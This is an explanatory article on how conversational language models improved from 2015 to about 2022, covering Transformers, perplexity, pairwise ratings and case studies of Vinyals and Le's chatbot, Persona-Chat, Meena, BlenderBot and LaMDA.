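# Capability gains in conversational language models, 2015 to 2025: dialogue, reasoning and prose

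## What is a conversational language model, and what counts as progress?

A conversational language model is a program that carries on a written conversation by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are well-known examples. Each is built on a language model, which the university textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines as a system that assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words before it. In 2015 such programs could manage a simple exchange, with answers of a few words that often contradicted one another. By 2025 they could keep up long conversations, solve competition mathematics problems, and write essays and stories on request. Conversation, reasoning and prose have not improved at the same rate, and researchers cannot measure all of them in the same way.

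### How a model produces a reply

Language models work with tokens, which are words or parts of words. In English, a token is usually a whole word. Other languages tend to need more tokens per word. Jurafsky and Martin, for example, count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words.

Suppose a user types "Who wrote The Origin of Species?" into a chat window. The chat program combines the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far and the new question, in that order. It splits this text into tokens, replaces each token with a list of numbers called an embedding, and passes the lists through a neural network, a large arrangement of simple arithmetic units. The network's parameters, the numbers that determine what it computes, were set by earlier training. The network outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the probability for "Charles" should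 be high. The program chooses a token, appends it to the input and runs the network again on the longer text, repeating this until it chooses a special token that marks the end of the reply.

The choice of token usually involves chance. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a text that begins "So long and thanks for", and limit the vocabulary to four tokens: "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A program that always took the most likely token would write generic, repetitive text, and the same text every time. Most systems therefore sample, drawing a token at random according to the probabilities, so "the" comes up in about one run out of three. But a real vocabulary contains so many unlikely tokens that sampling picks them often enough to produce strange sentences. Developers limit this by lowering the temperature, a number by which the program divides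 the network's raw scores before converting them into probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises to 0.59 and that of "that" falls to 0.02. At 0.1, the probability of "all" reaches 0.95.

The parameters do not change while the model answers, so a user's earlier message can affect the reply only if the program includes it in the input again. If a model contradicts its own earlier statement, either the statement was no longer in the input or the network failed to use it. The amount of earlier text that a network can use therefore limits how consistent a conversation can be, and this amount differed greatly between the networks of 2015 and those of 2025.

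### Recurrent networks and Transformers

A recurrent network processes text one token at a time. It stores what came before in a single list of numbers, the hidden state, which it updates at each step by the rule h_t = g(U h_(t−1) + W e_t). Here h_t is the new state, h_(t−1) the old one, e_t the embedding of the current token, U and W are learned weights, and g is a fixed function. Jurafsky and Martin note that the hidden state can in principle hold information from the very first word. In practice, a course page from Aalto University explains, distant words often give too weak a signal for the network to learn from. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), introduced in 1997, adds a separate memory cell to address this, but it still made little use of distant text. *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (Khandelwal, He and colleagues, 2018) measured how much worse an LSTM's predictions became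 when the earlier text was cut to various lengths. Text more than about 200 tokens back, or some nine sentences in the material studied, made hardly any difference. Shuffling the words beyond the most recent 50 tokens did not make the predictions worse, but replacing them with random words did. The network had evidently kept the topic of the distant text but not its word order. The study used newspaper and encyclopedia text, so the figures may not carry over exactly to dialogue. Still, a chatbot built on such a network could easily lose a detail such as where the user lived after a dozen short exchanges.

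*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, a network that uses an operation called attention instead of recurrence. For each position in the text, a Transformer language model computes how much weight to give every earlier position, then combines information from all of them using those weights. It can therefore access a remark from the start of a conversation as directly as the latest one. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes a second advantage, which is that a Transformer can process all the positions of a training text at once, whereas a recurrent network must process them in order. However, the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the text's length, so a conversation twice as long takes four times as much computation in this step. By August 2026 Jurafsky and Martin were describing inputs of "hundreds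 of thousands of tokens or more" as normal. That is on the order of a thousand times the reach of the LSTM, though the two figures do not measure quite the same thing, because Khandelwal and colleagues measured how much text their network actually used, whereas an input limit is only the amount a Transformer can accept.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and prompting

The parameters come mainly from pretraining. Developers collect a very large body of text, mostly from the web, and have the network predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next tokens. To predict them well, a network has to pick up a good deal about the world. Jurafsky and Martin point to sentences such as "The square root of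 4 is 2", where predicting the last word well takes some arithmetic.

A pretrained model continues a text, which is not always the same as answering it. In an early failure that Jurafsky and Martin reprint, a user asked for an explanation of the moon landing for a six-year-old, and the model produced a request to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. This is a plausible continuation, since both lines could appear in a list of exercises, but it is useless as a reply. Developers address the problem by fine-tuning, which means training the pretrained model further on a smaller, chosen set of texts. For a chatbot, the set typically contains tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions, each with a suitable response, and the training adjusts the model only on the response tokens. Modern systems then go through preference training, which favours the answers that people prefer, and reinforcement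 learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

Prompting steers a model through its input, without changing its parameters. The user may give an instruction, describe a role or include a few worked examples. The examples seem to convey the task and the format of the answer more than its content, since Jurafsky and Martin report that even examples with wrong answers can improve a model's results. Prompting makes progress harder to measure because the same model may do well or badly at a task depending on how the request is worded. A test score therefore reflects both the model and the prompt, and an improvement from one year to the next may come partly from either.

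### Perplexity

The measure that lies closest to the training itself is perplexity, which expresses how uncertain a model is about a text. For a text of n tokens,

Perplexity = (p_1 × p_2 × … × p_n)^(−1/n)

where p_i is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token, given all the tokens before it. Take the question "Where do you live?" and the four-token reply "I live in Paris". Suppose that a model gives these tokens the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/16. The product is 1/256, the fourth root of 256 is 4, and so the perplexity is 4. On average the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens at every step. Lower values are better. *Probabilistic Language Models 1.0*, a set of notes on the subject, gives two reference points: a model that predicts every word with certainty has a perplexity of 1, and one that rolls an even die with a side for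 each word in the vocabulary has a perplexity equal to the size of the vocabulary.

Perplexity depends on how a model divides text into tokens. If another model splits "Paris" into two tokens and gives the whole reply the same probability of 1/256, its perplexity is lower, at about 3.0 (the fifth root of 256), although it has predicted the reply no better. Jurafsky and Martin therefore recommend using perplexity to compare models that share a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

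Perplexity also has a more basic limit, because researchers usually compute it on text that people wrote rather than on the model's own replies. It therefore doesn't measure whether a model contradicts itself, for example by saying it is in Paris in one reply and in London two replies later. A fall in perplexity shows that a model has become better at predicting human text, but researchers need other tests to find out whether it has also become a better conversation partner or better at arithmetic.

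### Dialogue, reasoning and prose

Dialogue is the ability to hold a relevant and consistent conversation on any subject. Reasoning is the ability to reach correct answers through several steps. Prose quality is how good the writing is to read. A single reply can draw on all three, as when a model explains a proof to a user, but a model can be good at one without being good at the others. It may give a correct solution that is tedious to read, or be pleasant to talk to but make arithmetic mistakes.

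Reasoning allows the firmest evidence of progress. In a school problem that Jurafsky and Martin reproduce, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. That makes 96 cookies, so each person gets 6. A program can check a model's final answer to this and thousands of other problems without relying on anyone's taste. The check is imperfect, because a model can reach the right number by faulty steps or reproduce an answer from its training text, which researchers call contamination. But anyone who runs the same test on the same model with the same prompt should get nearly the same score.

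A conversation can't be marked against a list of correct answers. Some faults are clear, such as a contradiction or a reply to a question nobody asked, but a conversation can avoid them all and still be dull. Prose is even harder to check. Jurafsky and Martin quote a test prompt that requires an essay to have more than 30 sentences and contain the words "waste", "material" and "meal". A program can confirm that an essay meets these requirements, but this has little to do with whether anyone would want to read it to the end. Dialogue and prose therefore need a judge, either a person or a language model standing in for one, and the result depends partly on who the judge is.

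### Pairwise comparison and ratings

Judges can score each text, or they can compare two texts and pick the better one. With the second method, called pairwise comparison, judges don't need to agree on what seven out of ten means. Its best-known use is Chatbot Arena, a public website. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), the research organization LMSYS launched the site in May 2023, and it had collected over 3 million votes by April 2025. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the procedure. A visitor writes a prompt, and two models that the site has selected answer side by side, without their names. The visitor can continue the conversation and then votes that A is better, B is better, they tie or both are bad. The site shows the names only after the vote.

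To turn many such votes into a ranking, the site gives each model a rating R such that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If A leads B by 100 points, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25. Ten to the power of −0.25 is about 0.56, and 1/1.56 is about 0.64. A should therefore win about 64% of the time and B about 36%, even though a 100-point lead may look decisive on a leaderboard. A's expected win rate is 50% when the ratings are equal, 76% with a 200-point lead and 91% with a 400-point lead.

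The formula comes from the Elo system used in chess, which updates ratings after each contest. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the new rating as the old one plus K × (S − E), where S is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, E is the predicted probability of winning, and K sets the size of the update. With K at 32, a model that leads by 100 points gains about 12 points if it wins and loses about 20 if it is beaten. Chatbot Arena now fits all the ratings at once to the full record of votes, using the Bradley-Terry statistical model, which has the same form. The guide gives the standard error of a rating as roughly 400 divided by the square root of the number of votes, which is 40 points after 100 votes and 4 points after 10,000.

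A rating has meaning only relative to the other models in the pool, since adding 500 points to every model would leave every prediction unchanged. The formula also ranks all models on a single scale, which real preferences may not fit. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 64% of the time, the best fit gives all three models equal ratings and wrongly predicts an even contest in every pairing. Something similar could happen if one model were strong in mathematics and another in storytelling. Visitors to the Arena choose their own requests, so an overall rating cannot show which of these abilities has improved.

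### Selected samples

Many people first learn what a new chatbot can do from examples posted by others, such as a witty exchange or a striking poem. Because the program samples its tokens, each example is one of many possible outputs, and the person who posted it may have generated many others. Suppose that a model writes a good story once in 20 attempts. Someone who generates 50 stories has a 92% chance of getting at least one good one to publish (1 − 0.95^50). A model that succeeds half the time could produce a similar example, so readers cannot tell the two models apart unless they know how many attempts there were and how the poster chose among them. The choice of prompts and the user's side of the conversation also matter, since an experienced user can steer a chatbot away from subjects it handles badly.

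A hand-picked sample shows that something is possible, which is sometimes enough. A correct proof of an open problem, for example, counts no matter how many failed attempts came before it. But a person who relies on a chatbot every day needs to know how often it succeeds, and a short run of good results is a poor guide to that, even when nobody has selected them. A model that succeeds three times out of four will still succeed ten times in a row about 6% of the time. Small failure rates also add up over a conversation. If each reply independently has a 95% chance of being sound, only about 36% of 20-reply conversations will be free of faults.

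## What could a chatbot trained in 2015 do?

*A Neural Conversational Model* (Vinyals and Le, 2015) described a chatbot that learned to reply from recorded conversations alone, without hand-written rules. Even the most successful chatbots of the time relied largely on simple pattern-matching rules and databases of typical exchanges, according to *Can Chatbots Think Before They Talk?*, a Communications of the ACM news article on the work. Vinyals and Le, both at Google, trained one version on helpdesk chats and another on film subtitles. Both versions could give short, relevant answers to simple questions, but they also contradicted themselves, sometimes in consecutive replies.

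### The sequence-to-sequence method

Vinyals and Le built their chatbot with a method from machine translation. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) had used it to translate English sentences into French. A translation program and a chatbot both take in one string of words and put out another, usually of a different length. Vinyals and Le replaced the pairs of English and French sentences in the training data with pairs of messages and replies.

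An LSTM, a recurrent network with a memory cell, reads a message such as "does a cat have a tail?" one token at a time and updates its state, a list of numbers, after each token. Once it reads the special symbol that marks the end of the message, this state is all it retains of the message. Vinyals and Le call it the "thought vector". It has the same length whether the message contains three words or thirty. In the translation network of Sutskever and colleagues, it held 8,000 numbers.

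From this state the network writes the reply token by token, in the same kind of loop as today's chatbots, except that the program takes the most likely word each time, beginning here with "yes". The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities at each step:

p(reply | message) = p(y_1 | v) × p(y_2 | v, y_1) × … × p(y_n | v, y_1, …, y_(n−1))

Here v is the state after the message, and y_1 to y_n are the tokens of the reply, including the end symbol. Training adjusts the parameters to raise this product for the replies that people gave.

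Greedy decoding chooses the most likely word at every step. Beam search, a common alternative, keeps several partial replies at once and discards the least likely ones as it extends them. Both methods aim for the single most probable reply and make no random choices.

Packing a whole message into one state makes learning harder, because part of the output may depend on something the network read many words earlier. Sutskever and colleagues found that their English-to-French network translated much better when it read the English sentence backwards, and its perplexity fell from 5.8 to 4.7. They believe this helped because it put the first English words close to the first French words.

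### The helpdesk model

The two chatbots differed in size and in the text from which they learned:

| | Helpdesk model | Film-subtitle model |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM layers | 1 | 2 |
| Memory cells per layer | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| Vocabulary | 20,000 words | 100,000 words |
| Training text | 30 million tokens | 923 million tokens |
| Perplexity | 8 | 17 |
| Perplexity of an n-gram model | 18 | 28 |

An n-gram model predicts each word from counts of how often it followed the few words before it. The 5-gram model for the subtitles used the previous four words. The LSTM's perplexity of 17, compared with the 5-gram model's 28, means that it gave the actual next word about 1.6 times the probability on average. At that rate, it would give a six-word line about 20 times the probability. The two neural models' perplexities of 8 and 17 can't be compared with each other because they come from different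 texts and vocabularies.

The helpdesk data came from a chat service where specialists helped customers with computer problems. A typical conversation was about 400 words long. In one simulated session, a user could not reach a private network. The model asked about the operating system, the error message and whether the user was at home or at work. It then sent the user to a web page that did contain information about network access, and the user reported that the connection now worked.

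A session about a crashing browser went less smoothly. The user said early on that the computer ran Linux. The model later asked whether it was a Windows machine, remarked that it had Linux on it, and in the next line asked whether it ran Windows XP or Windows 7. The model also offered to take remote control of the computer, although it could only produce text. It had evidently learned what specialists write at that stage of a chat. Because the sessions were simulated, their successful endings are not evidence that the model could fix a real fault.

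### The film-subtitle model

Subtitles cover far more subjects than helpdesk chats, but they are poor records of conversation because they do not mark who is speaking. Vinyals and Le trained the network to predict each line from the previous line only. They treated every line as a reply, so some training pairs were one character continuing to talk.

The model could make small talk. It gave its name as Julia and its year of birth as 1977. When the user wrote "my name is david. what is my name?", it answered "david", and when the user changed the name to John, it answered "john". These answers didn't require memory of earlier messages, because the name and the question were in the same message. Each training example included only one earlier line, so the model was never trained to recall a name from several turns back.

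The model's answers to general knowledge questions were uneven. It correctly said that a cat has a tail and cannot fly. It gave a cat four legs, a spider three and a centipede eight. It answered "four" for two plus two, but "seventy-two" for ten minus two. Vinyals and Le saw simple forms of common-sense reasoning in such exchanges, and they point out that most of the questions, apart from the opening small talk, did not appear in the training set. The model could not have copied those answers from identical questions, though it may have learned from similar ones. Its arithmetic errors suggest that it had learned which answers sound right but not how to work them out.

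In the conversation on morality, the user stayed on one subject for 19 questions and remarks, repeatedly asking what morality is. The model defined immorality as "the fact that you have a child", then said it had no ethics, and at one point told the user "you're not a cop". Near the end it replied that it was not in the mood for a philosophical debate. Many of these lines would be plausible retorts in a film scene, and a few fit the message just before them, but the model neither answered the question nor kept to a position.

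The model contradicted itself within two questions. When asked "what is your job?", it replied that it was a lawyer, and when asked "what do you do?", it replied that it was a doctor. Films contain plenty of lawyers and doctors, so each reply was likely enough by itself, but nothing in the training made the model answer consistently as one character.

Vinyals and Le wrote that their chatbot's lack of a consistent personality was perhaps a more serious drawback than its short and sometimes unsatisfying answers. They expected this to make the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, difficult for the system. They also criticized their training goal, because the network learned only to predict what comes next, while people generally talk to exchange information and achieve something over a longer stretch. The network had no component for keeping its answers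 consistent or for supplying general knowledge about the world. They concluded that realistic conversation might require substantial modifications.

### How representative are the dialogues?

Vinyals and Le introduce the film dialogues as a few samples that helped them understand what the model could do. They do not say how many conversations they held or how they chose which ones to print. By contrast, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) state in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* that they sampled their printed examples at random, "without cherry picking".

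The two researchers' paper reports successes but also failures, including the spider, the subtraction, the morality conversation and the lawyer who became a doctor. It describes using greedy decoding, which always returns the same reply to the same input, so the researchers could not repeat a question until a good answer turned up. They could still choose what to ask, how to word it, when to stop and which conversations to print.

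The evidence is better for single questions, because Vinyals and Le published the model's answers to 200 of them. In *Item Response Theory for Efficient Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Sedoc and Ungar (2020) showed these answers to new judges alongside those of other systems. The judges clearly preferred the 2015 answers to those of several later networks of the same general type. Their preferences showed no statistically significant difference between the 2015 answers and those of DialoGPT and Blender, two much newer chatbots from Microsoft and Facebook, or even answers written by people. Sedoc and Ungar caution that they had too few ratings to tell whether the model was worse than the human writers.

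The researchers may have adjusted the model, knowingly or not, until it did well on the 200 hand-crafted questions. Sedoc and Ungar mention this possibility, known as overfitting, alongside the simpler one that such networks are hard to train properly. Nobody outside Google could test these explanations on the original model, because the company did not release it. Sedoc, Ippolito and colleagues (2019), in *ChatEval*, tried both their own reconstructions and those available online, but human judges rated none as highly as the original.

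The longer dialogues were selected, and it is unclear how typical they are of the model's output, so they may be cherry-picked. Readers can inspect the full set of 200 answers, but these may overstate the model's ability if its makers developed it with those questions in mind.

### The comparison with CleverBot

Vinyals and Le used the 200 questions to compare their model with CleverBot, a popular online chatbot. Four people saw both answers to each question and either picked the better one or declared a tie. A verdict counted if at least three of the four agreed. The neural model won 97 questions and CleverBot 60, with 20 ties and 23 questions on which the judges disagreed.

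Leaving out the ties and disagreements, the neural model won 97 of 157 questions, or 62%. On the rating scale introduced in the previous section, this corresponds to a lead of

400 × log10(97/60) ≈ 83 points.

The lead shrinks to about 74 points if each tie counts as half a win for each side, and to about 65 if disagreements are counted the same way. Because only 157 questions were decided, chance alone gives the 83-point estimate a range of roughly 30 to 140 points. Requiring three judges to agree also removed many close calls, so a rating fitted to the individual votes would probably show a smaller lead.

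Judges could prefer one chatbot's reply to another's even if it was not a good answer. When asked about the deepest spot in the world, the neural model replied "The pacific ocean" and CleverBot replied "What?" When asked for thirty plus forty, the neural model replied "Sixty?" and CleverBot asked what they should talk about, and the judges disagreed about which reply was better.

Vinyals and Le describe CleverBot as rule-based, which is not quite accurate. Its maker, Existor, explains in *Cleverbot Data for Machine Learning* (2016) that the program stores what users write and answers with a line from this collection. It chooses the line by comparing the whole current conversation with earlier ones, and at the time it drew on 279 million stored exchanges. A test of isolated questions removes most of the context CleverBot was built to use, but longer conversations would not necessarily have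 favoured it, since Existor admits that it changes topic suddenly and forgets names.

Single questions also cannot reveal the neural model's worst fault, which is that it contradicts itself. A judge who sees only "what is your job?" has no reason to object to "i'm a lawyer", and neither does another judge who sees the answer "i'm a doctor". Nor can single questions test whether a chatbot remembers what the user said, develops a subject or knows when to ask something in return. In Communications of the ACM, Bruce Wilcox, whose hand-written chatbots had won four of the previous six Loebner Prizes, a competition based on the Turing test, called a bot that merely answers questions a "query responder" and said that his own could stay on a topic and volunteer information.

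People's ratings of single replies partly predict their ratings of whole conversations. Lee, Lim and Sedoc (2020), in *An Evaluation Protocol for Generative Conversational Systems*, cite a correlation of 0.6 between the two, which would mean that ratings of single replies account for about 36% of the variation in ratings of conversations. They also report that the two sets of human answers to the 200 questions averaged just 2.9 and 5.4 words, so a model that could write only short replies was at little disadvantage on this test. The choice of questions can also bias the result. For this reason, *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020), which introduced Google's chatbot Meena, adds conversations of 14 to 28 turns in which people talk about whatever they like.

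### Why the replies were dull

In the morality conversation, the model answered with some form of "i don't know" four times. This was a general weakness of such networks. Li and colleagues, working at Microsoft, trained a four-layer LSTM on 20 million pairs of lines from the same subtitle collection and asked for its name. The most likely reply was "I don't know," and "My name is Robert" ranked far lower. In another of their tests on subtitles, "I don't know" and three other stock phrases made up 32% of all replies.

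"I don't know" is common in films, but Li and colleagues found it in only 0.45% of the sentences in their training data. The program says it more often than that because of how it chooses a reply. Suppose that 2% of film characters answer "I don't know" when asked their name, and the others all give a name. The names are spread over hundreds of different replies, and perhaps none of them reaches 2%. A program that always looks for the single likeliest reply will then say "I don't know" every time, even though the network has correctly learned that people nearly always give a name. "I don't know" can also follow almost any other question, whereas "My name is Robert" fits very few.

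Li and colleagues therefore changed the score by which the program ranks replies. It no longer picks the reply with the highest log p(reply | message), but the one with the highest value of

log p(reply | message) − λ log p(reply)

where p(reply) is the probability of the reply when the network knows nothing about the message, and λ is a weight that sets how strongly to penalize common replies. With invented probabilities, natural logarithms and a λ of 0.5, the calculation for "what is your name?" looks like this:

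| Reply | p(reply given message) | p(reply) | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know." | 0.02 | 0.004 | −3.91 | −1.15 |
| "My name is Robert." | 0.005 | 0.0001 | −5.30 | −0.69 |

"I don't know" wins under the old score, because −3.91 is the higher number, but "My name is Robert" wins under the new one. With these probabilities, the order changes once λ exceeds about 0.38. At a λ of 1, the score measures only how much the message raises the probability of the reply, which is by a factor of 5 for "I don't know" and 50 for "My name is Robert". Statisticians call the logarithm of this factor mutual information, so the method is called maximum mutual information.

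In practice the penalty also lowered the scores of ordinary, grammatical phrasing, and the program began to produce ungrammatical replies. Li and colleagues therefore penalized only the first few words. They also tried a second version, in which the program collects a long list of likely replies by beam search, then moves up those from which another network, trained to predict messages from replies, can best predict the original message. "I don't know" ranks low because it gives hardly any clue to the question.

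Both versions changed only how the program selected from the original network's output. The dull replies were therefore partly a fault of selection, because the network already assigned some probability to more interesting ones. On the subtitles, the penalty on common replies more than tripled the share of different words in the output. In a test on 1,000 Twitter messages, judges preferred the second version's replies to the standard system's by a modest average margin of 0.11. The judges had been told to favour the more specific reply, which the method was designed to produce. The team also reported gains on BLEU, which measures word overlap with human replies, but such automatic scores have turned out to agree poorly with human judgments of open conversation.

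Google Research's *Computer, respond to this email* (2015) introduced Smart Reply, a product that used a sequence-to-sequence model to suggest short answers to emails. An early prototype had the same problem. It suggested "I love you" in response to almost anything, because the phrase was common in the training data and was a safe guess. The engineers fixed this in much the same way, by adjusting each reply's probability for how common the reply was in general.

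The dull replies that Li and colleagues observed make the lively samples from Vinyals and Le harder to interpret. When asked its name, Vinyals and Le's film model replied "i'm julia". Their network and training set were larger, and they used greedy decoding, which tends to give more varied replies than the wide beam search that Li's team used. These differences could explain the livelier replies even if Vinyals and Le did not select their best samples for publication. But the samples are not typical of every network trained on subtitles by this method.

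A more specific reply could still be wrong. With the penalty in place, the candidate answers to "How old are you?" included "Twenty-eight", "Five" and "Long", and those to the question about the chatbot's name included "Blue!", "Peter" and "Tyler". The new score favoured replies that suited the question, but it did nothing to make the chatbot give the same name when the user asked again.

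## How did dialogue become coherent between 2016 and 2022?

A network trained on film subtitles learns from the lines of thousands of characters, and nothing in its training makes it speak consistently as one of them. Zhang, Dinan and colleagues tried to solve this in *Personalizing Dialogue Agents* (2018) by giving the chatbot a written description of a character. Over the next four years, other researchers built far larger models, fine-tuned them on conversations that showed particular skills, and trained them on people's judgements of their answers.

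### Written profiles

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Facebook, paid crowd workers to write 1,155 short profiles of at least five sentences each, such as "I am a vegetarian. I like swimming." They paired workers at random, gave each worker a profile to act out, and asked the pairs to get to know each other. The resulting dataset, Persona-Chat, contains 10,907 conversations and 162,064 messages.

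The simplest way to use a profile is to put its sentences before the conversation, but this raised the perplexity of a sequence-to-sequence model from 38.1 to 40.5. A second design, which stored each sentence separately and used a form of attention to weigh their relevance at every word, had a perplexity of 34.5. Workers also rewrote the profiles in different words, so that "I like basketball" became "I am a big fan of Michael Jordan". With these profiles, the second model's perplexity was 38.2, no better than without a profile, so it seems to have relied largely on matching words.

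Workers also talked to the models and rated their consistency from 1 to 5, after 100 conversations with each. The sequence-to-sequence model without a profile scored 2.98, and the second design with a profile scored 3.14. The difference of 0.16 is smaller than its standard error of about 0.19, so it could easily be due to chance. A model trained on subtitles scored only 2.15, and people scored 4.36. The training conversations seem to have mattered more than the profile, although the test had the same get-to-know-you format as Persona-Chat, which favoured models trained on it. The profile did affect what the chatbot talked about. Workers asked to pick its profile out of two were right 72% of the time, compared with 51% for the model that had none.

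### Meena

Google's Meena had no written profile. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* examined whether a larger network and more data would be enough for a single network to hold a good conversation. Meena's developers collected public social media discussions, where replies branch out from a first message like a tree. They treated each path down the tree as a conversation and trained the network to predict each message from up to seven messages before it, whereas the 2015 film model had learned from only one.

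After filtering, the training data contained 40 billion words, or 61 billion tokens, about 66 times as many tokens as the film subtitles. The network was a Transformer variant with 2.6 billion parameters and a layout found by automated search. Google trained it for 30 days on 2,048 processor cores. It reached a perplexity of 10.2, and an ordinary Transformer came close at 10.7.

Meena could still process only 128 tokens of earlier conversation, or roughly 85 words, so seven messages fitted only if they were short. It could use what both speakers had said within that window.

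Meena's developers also changed how it chose its replies. Beam search, which looks for the single most probable reply, answered a question about the ocean with replies such as "I don't like the ocean. I love the ocean." The developers instead sampled 20 complete replies and kept the most probable. One sample for the same question mentioned snorkeling, a move to Hawaii and a degree in marine biology. Sampling 20 replies instead of one raised Meena's score on the team's main measure of quality by about ten percentage points.

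### The sensibleness and specificity average

That measure was the sensibleness and specificity average (SSA). For each reply, five crowd workers judged whether it made sense in context. They were to reject anything confusing, illogical, factually wrong or inconsistent with an earlier message. If a reply made sense, they also judged whether it was specific to the conversation. "That's nice" is a sensible response to someone who loves tennis, but it would fit dozens of other remarks. A reply that mentions Roger Federer is specific. The score is

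SSA = (share of replies that are sensible + share that are specific) / 2

The second question penalizes the evasive answers that had been common in earlier networks. The researchers demonstrated this with a trivial bot that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Workers found 70% of its replies sensible but none specific, for an SSA of 35%.

The team used two tests. One had 1,477 fixed openings of one to three messages, some of them taken from the questions that Vinyals and Le had used in 2015. The other was free conversation on any subject, which gave these results:

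| Speaker | Who chatted with it | SSA |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Company volunteers | 86% |
| Meena, full version | Crowd workers | 79% |
| Meena, base version | Crowd workers | 72% |
| Mitsuku | Company volunteers | 56% |
| CleverBot | Crowd workers | 56% |
| DialoGPT | Crowd workers | 48% |
| XiaoIce | Mandarin-speaking volunteers | 31% |

People's replies made sense 97% of the time and were specific 75% of the time. Mitsuku, a largely hand-written chatbot that had won the Loebner Prize five times, scored 72% for making sense and 40% for being specific.

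The comparison was not entirely fair to Meena's rivals. Microsoft had not released its program for choosing DialoGPT's replies, so the researchers had to write their own. They tested a reduced version of XiaoIce, a Chinese chatbot that Microsoft had designed for long-term engagement, and most volunteers shared one account, which confused its record of the user. The judgements were also fairly subjective, as workers agreed 76% of the time on sensibleness and 66% on specificity.

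Part of Meena's score came from how its replies were sampled and filtered, rather than from the network itself. In about a third of the base version's conversations, Meena began to repeat itself towards the end, telling one user over and over that it would love to go to Japan. The developers added a rule that discarded any candidate reply sharing a long stretch of text with an earlier one, which raised the SSA from 74% to 79%. Better sampling settings accounted for the other two points of the full version's lead over the base version.

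### Does lower perplexity mean better conversation?

The Google team trained many versions of Meena with different numbers of layers and lengths of training, then compared each version's perplexity with its SSA. Versions with lower perplexity scored higher, and a straight-line fit accounted for 93% of the variation in SSA. A plausible reason is that a network must use the earlier conversation to predict people's replies well. The team suggested that reducing perplexity further might bring a chatbot to the human score.

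This correlation applies to versions of one model that are trained on the same data and choose replies in the same way. These conditions matter, since Meena's developers raised the SSA of its full version by seven points without changing the network's perplexity. Roller, Dinan and colleagues at Facebook soon reported an exception in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020). They compared two of their own models and found that judges preferred to talk to the one with the higher perplexity 56% of the time.

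### BlenderBot and conversational skills

Roller and colleagues built the chatbot BlenderBot in versions with 90 million, 2.7 billion and 9.4 billion parameters. They pretrained it on 1.5 billion Reddit comments, then fine-tuned it on four much smaller collections of conversations by crowd workers. The first extended Persona-Chat. In the second, workers responded to emotional situations, and in the third, they discussed topics from Wikipedia. The fourth mixed all these skills in the same conversations.

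Judges read two whole conversations, one with BlenderBot and one with Meena, and said which speaker they would prefer to talk to for a long time. The best version of BlenderBot won 75% of these comparisons, and 65% when the question was which speaker sounded more human. By testing several versions, the team could see where the advantage came from:

| BlenderBot version | Fine-tuned on skills | Minimum reply of 20 tokens | Preferred to Meena |
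|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion parameters | No | Yes | 53% |
| 2.7 billion | Yes | No | 50% |
| 2.7 billion | Yes | Yes | 75% |
| 9.4 billion | Yes | Yes | 67% |
| 90 million | Yes | Yes | 61% |

The 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot had a clear lead only when it was both fine-tuned and made to write longer replies. Even the 90-million-parameter version beat Meena, a model about 29 times its size. BlenderBot's replies averaged 21 tokens with a minimum reply length and under 10 without it, while people chatting with each other averaged 18. Judges therefore found its replies more engaging partly because they were longer.

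When judges compared BlenderBot's conversations with those between two people, they chose BlenderBot 49% of the time. Roller and colleagues did not think they were close to solving open conversation, and explained why their test made it look that way. The chats began with "Hi!" and lasted about 14 turns, so they rarely went beyond pets and hobbies. In 100 conversations, BlenderBot used "do you have" 110 times, while people used it 6 times in the same number of messages. It tended to claim the same pets and favourite bands as the user. It sometimes contradicted itself, or asked what pets a user had after the user had mentioned a dog. Roller and colleagues attributed this last fault to a failure of inference, because it could happen even when the remark about the dog was still in the input. Like Meena, BlenderBot had a limit of 128 tokens, and it could not remember previous conversations.

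Roller and colleagues also tested BlenderBot with a pun about hay, Harvard and horses. It claimed to understand the joke but clearly did not. Meena had produced a similar joke, "Horses go to Hayvard", in a conversation that its developers picked out for publication.

### LaMDA

Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, scaled up Google's approach and added human ratings. Their largest model had 137 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as Meena, and learned from 1.56 trillion words of dialogue and other web text. Crowd workers then held 6,400 conversations with the model, and others marked its replies as sensible, specific or interesting. The developers trained the same network to predict these marks. The program could then generate several replies, discard any that the network rated unsafe, and choose the one with the highest value of

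3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

Thoppilan and colleagues tested models of three sizes before and after fine-tuning, so they could partly separate the effects of model size and fine-tuning. Larger models gave better conversation even without fine-tuning, but they were hardly any safer. Fine-tuning improved every measure at every size, using less than 0.001% as much data as pretraining. The largest fine-tuned model gave sensible replies 92.3% of the time, and the researchers estimated that pretraining alone might need a model several orders of magnitude larger to match it.

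LaMDA could also search for information and use it to revise its replies. In one example, its first draft contained the false claim that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired the painter Miró, whose career began some 50 years before her first solo exhibitions. LaMDA searched for both names, found no support for the claim, and replaced it with the correct statement that she had practised Japanese flower arrangement. Sources supported 73.2% of the replies in which LaMDA made factual claims.

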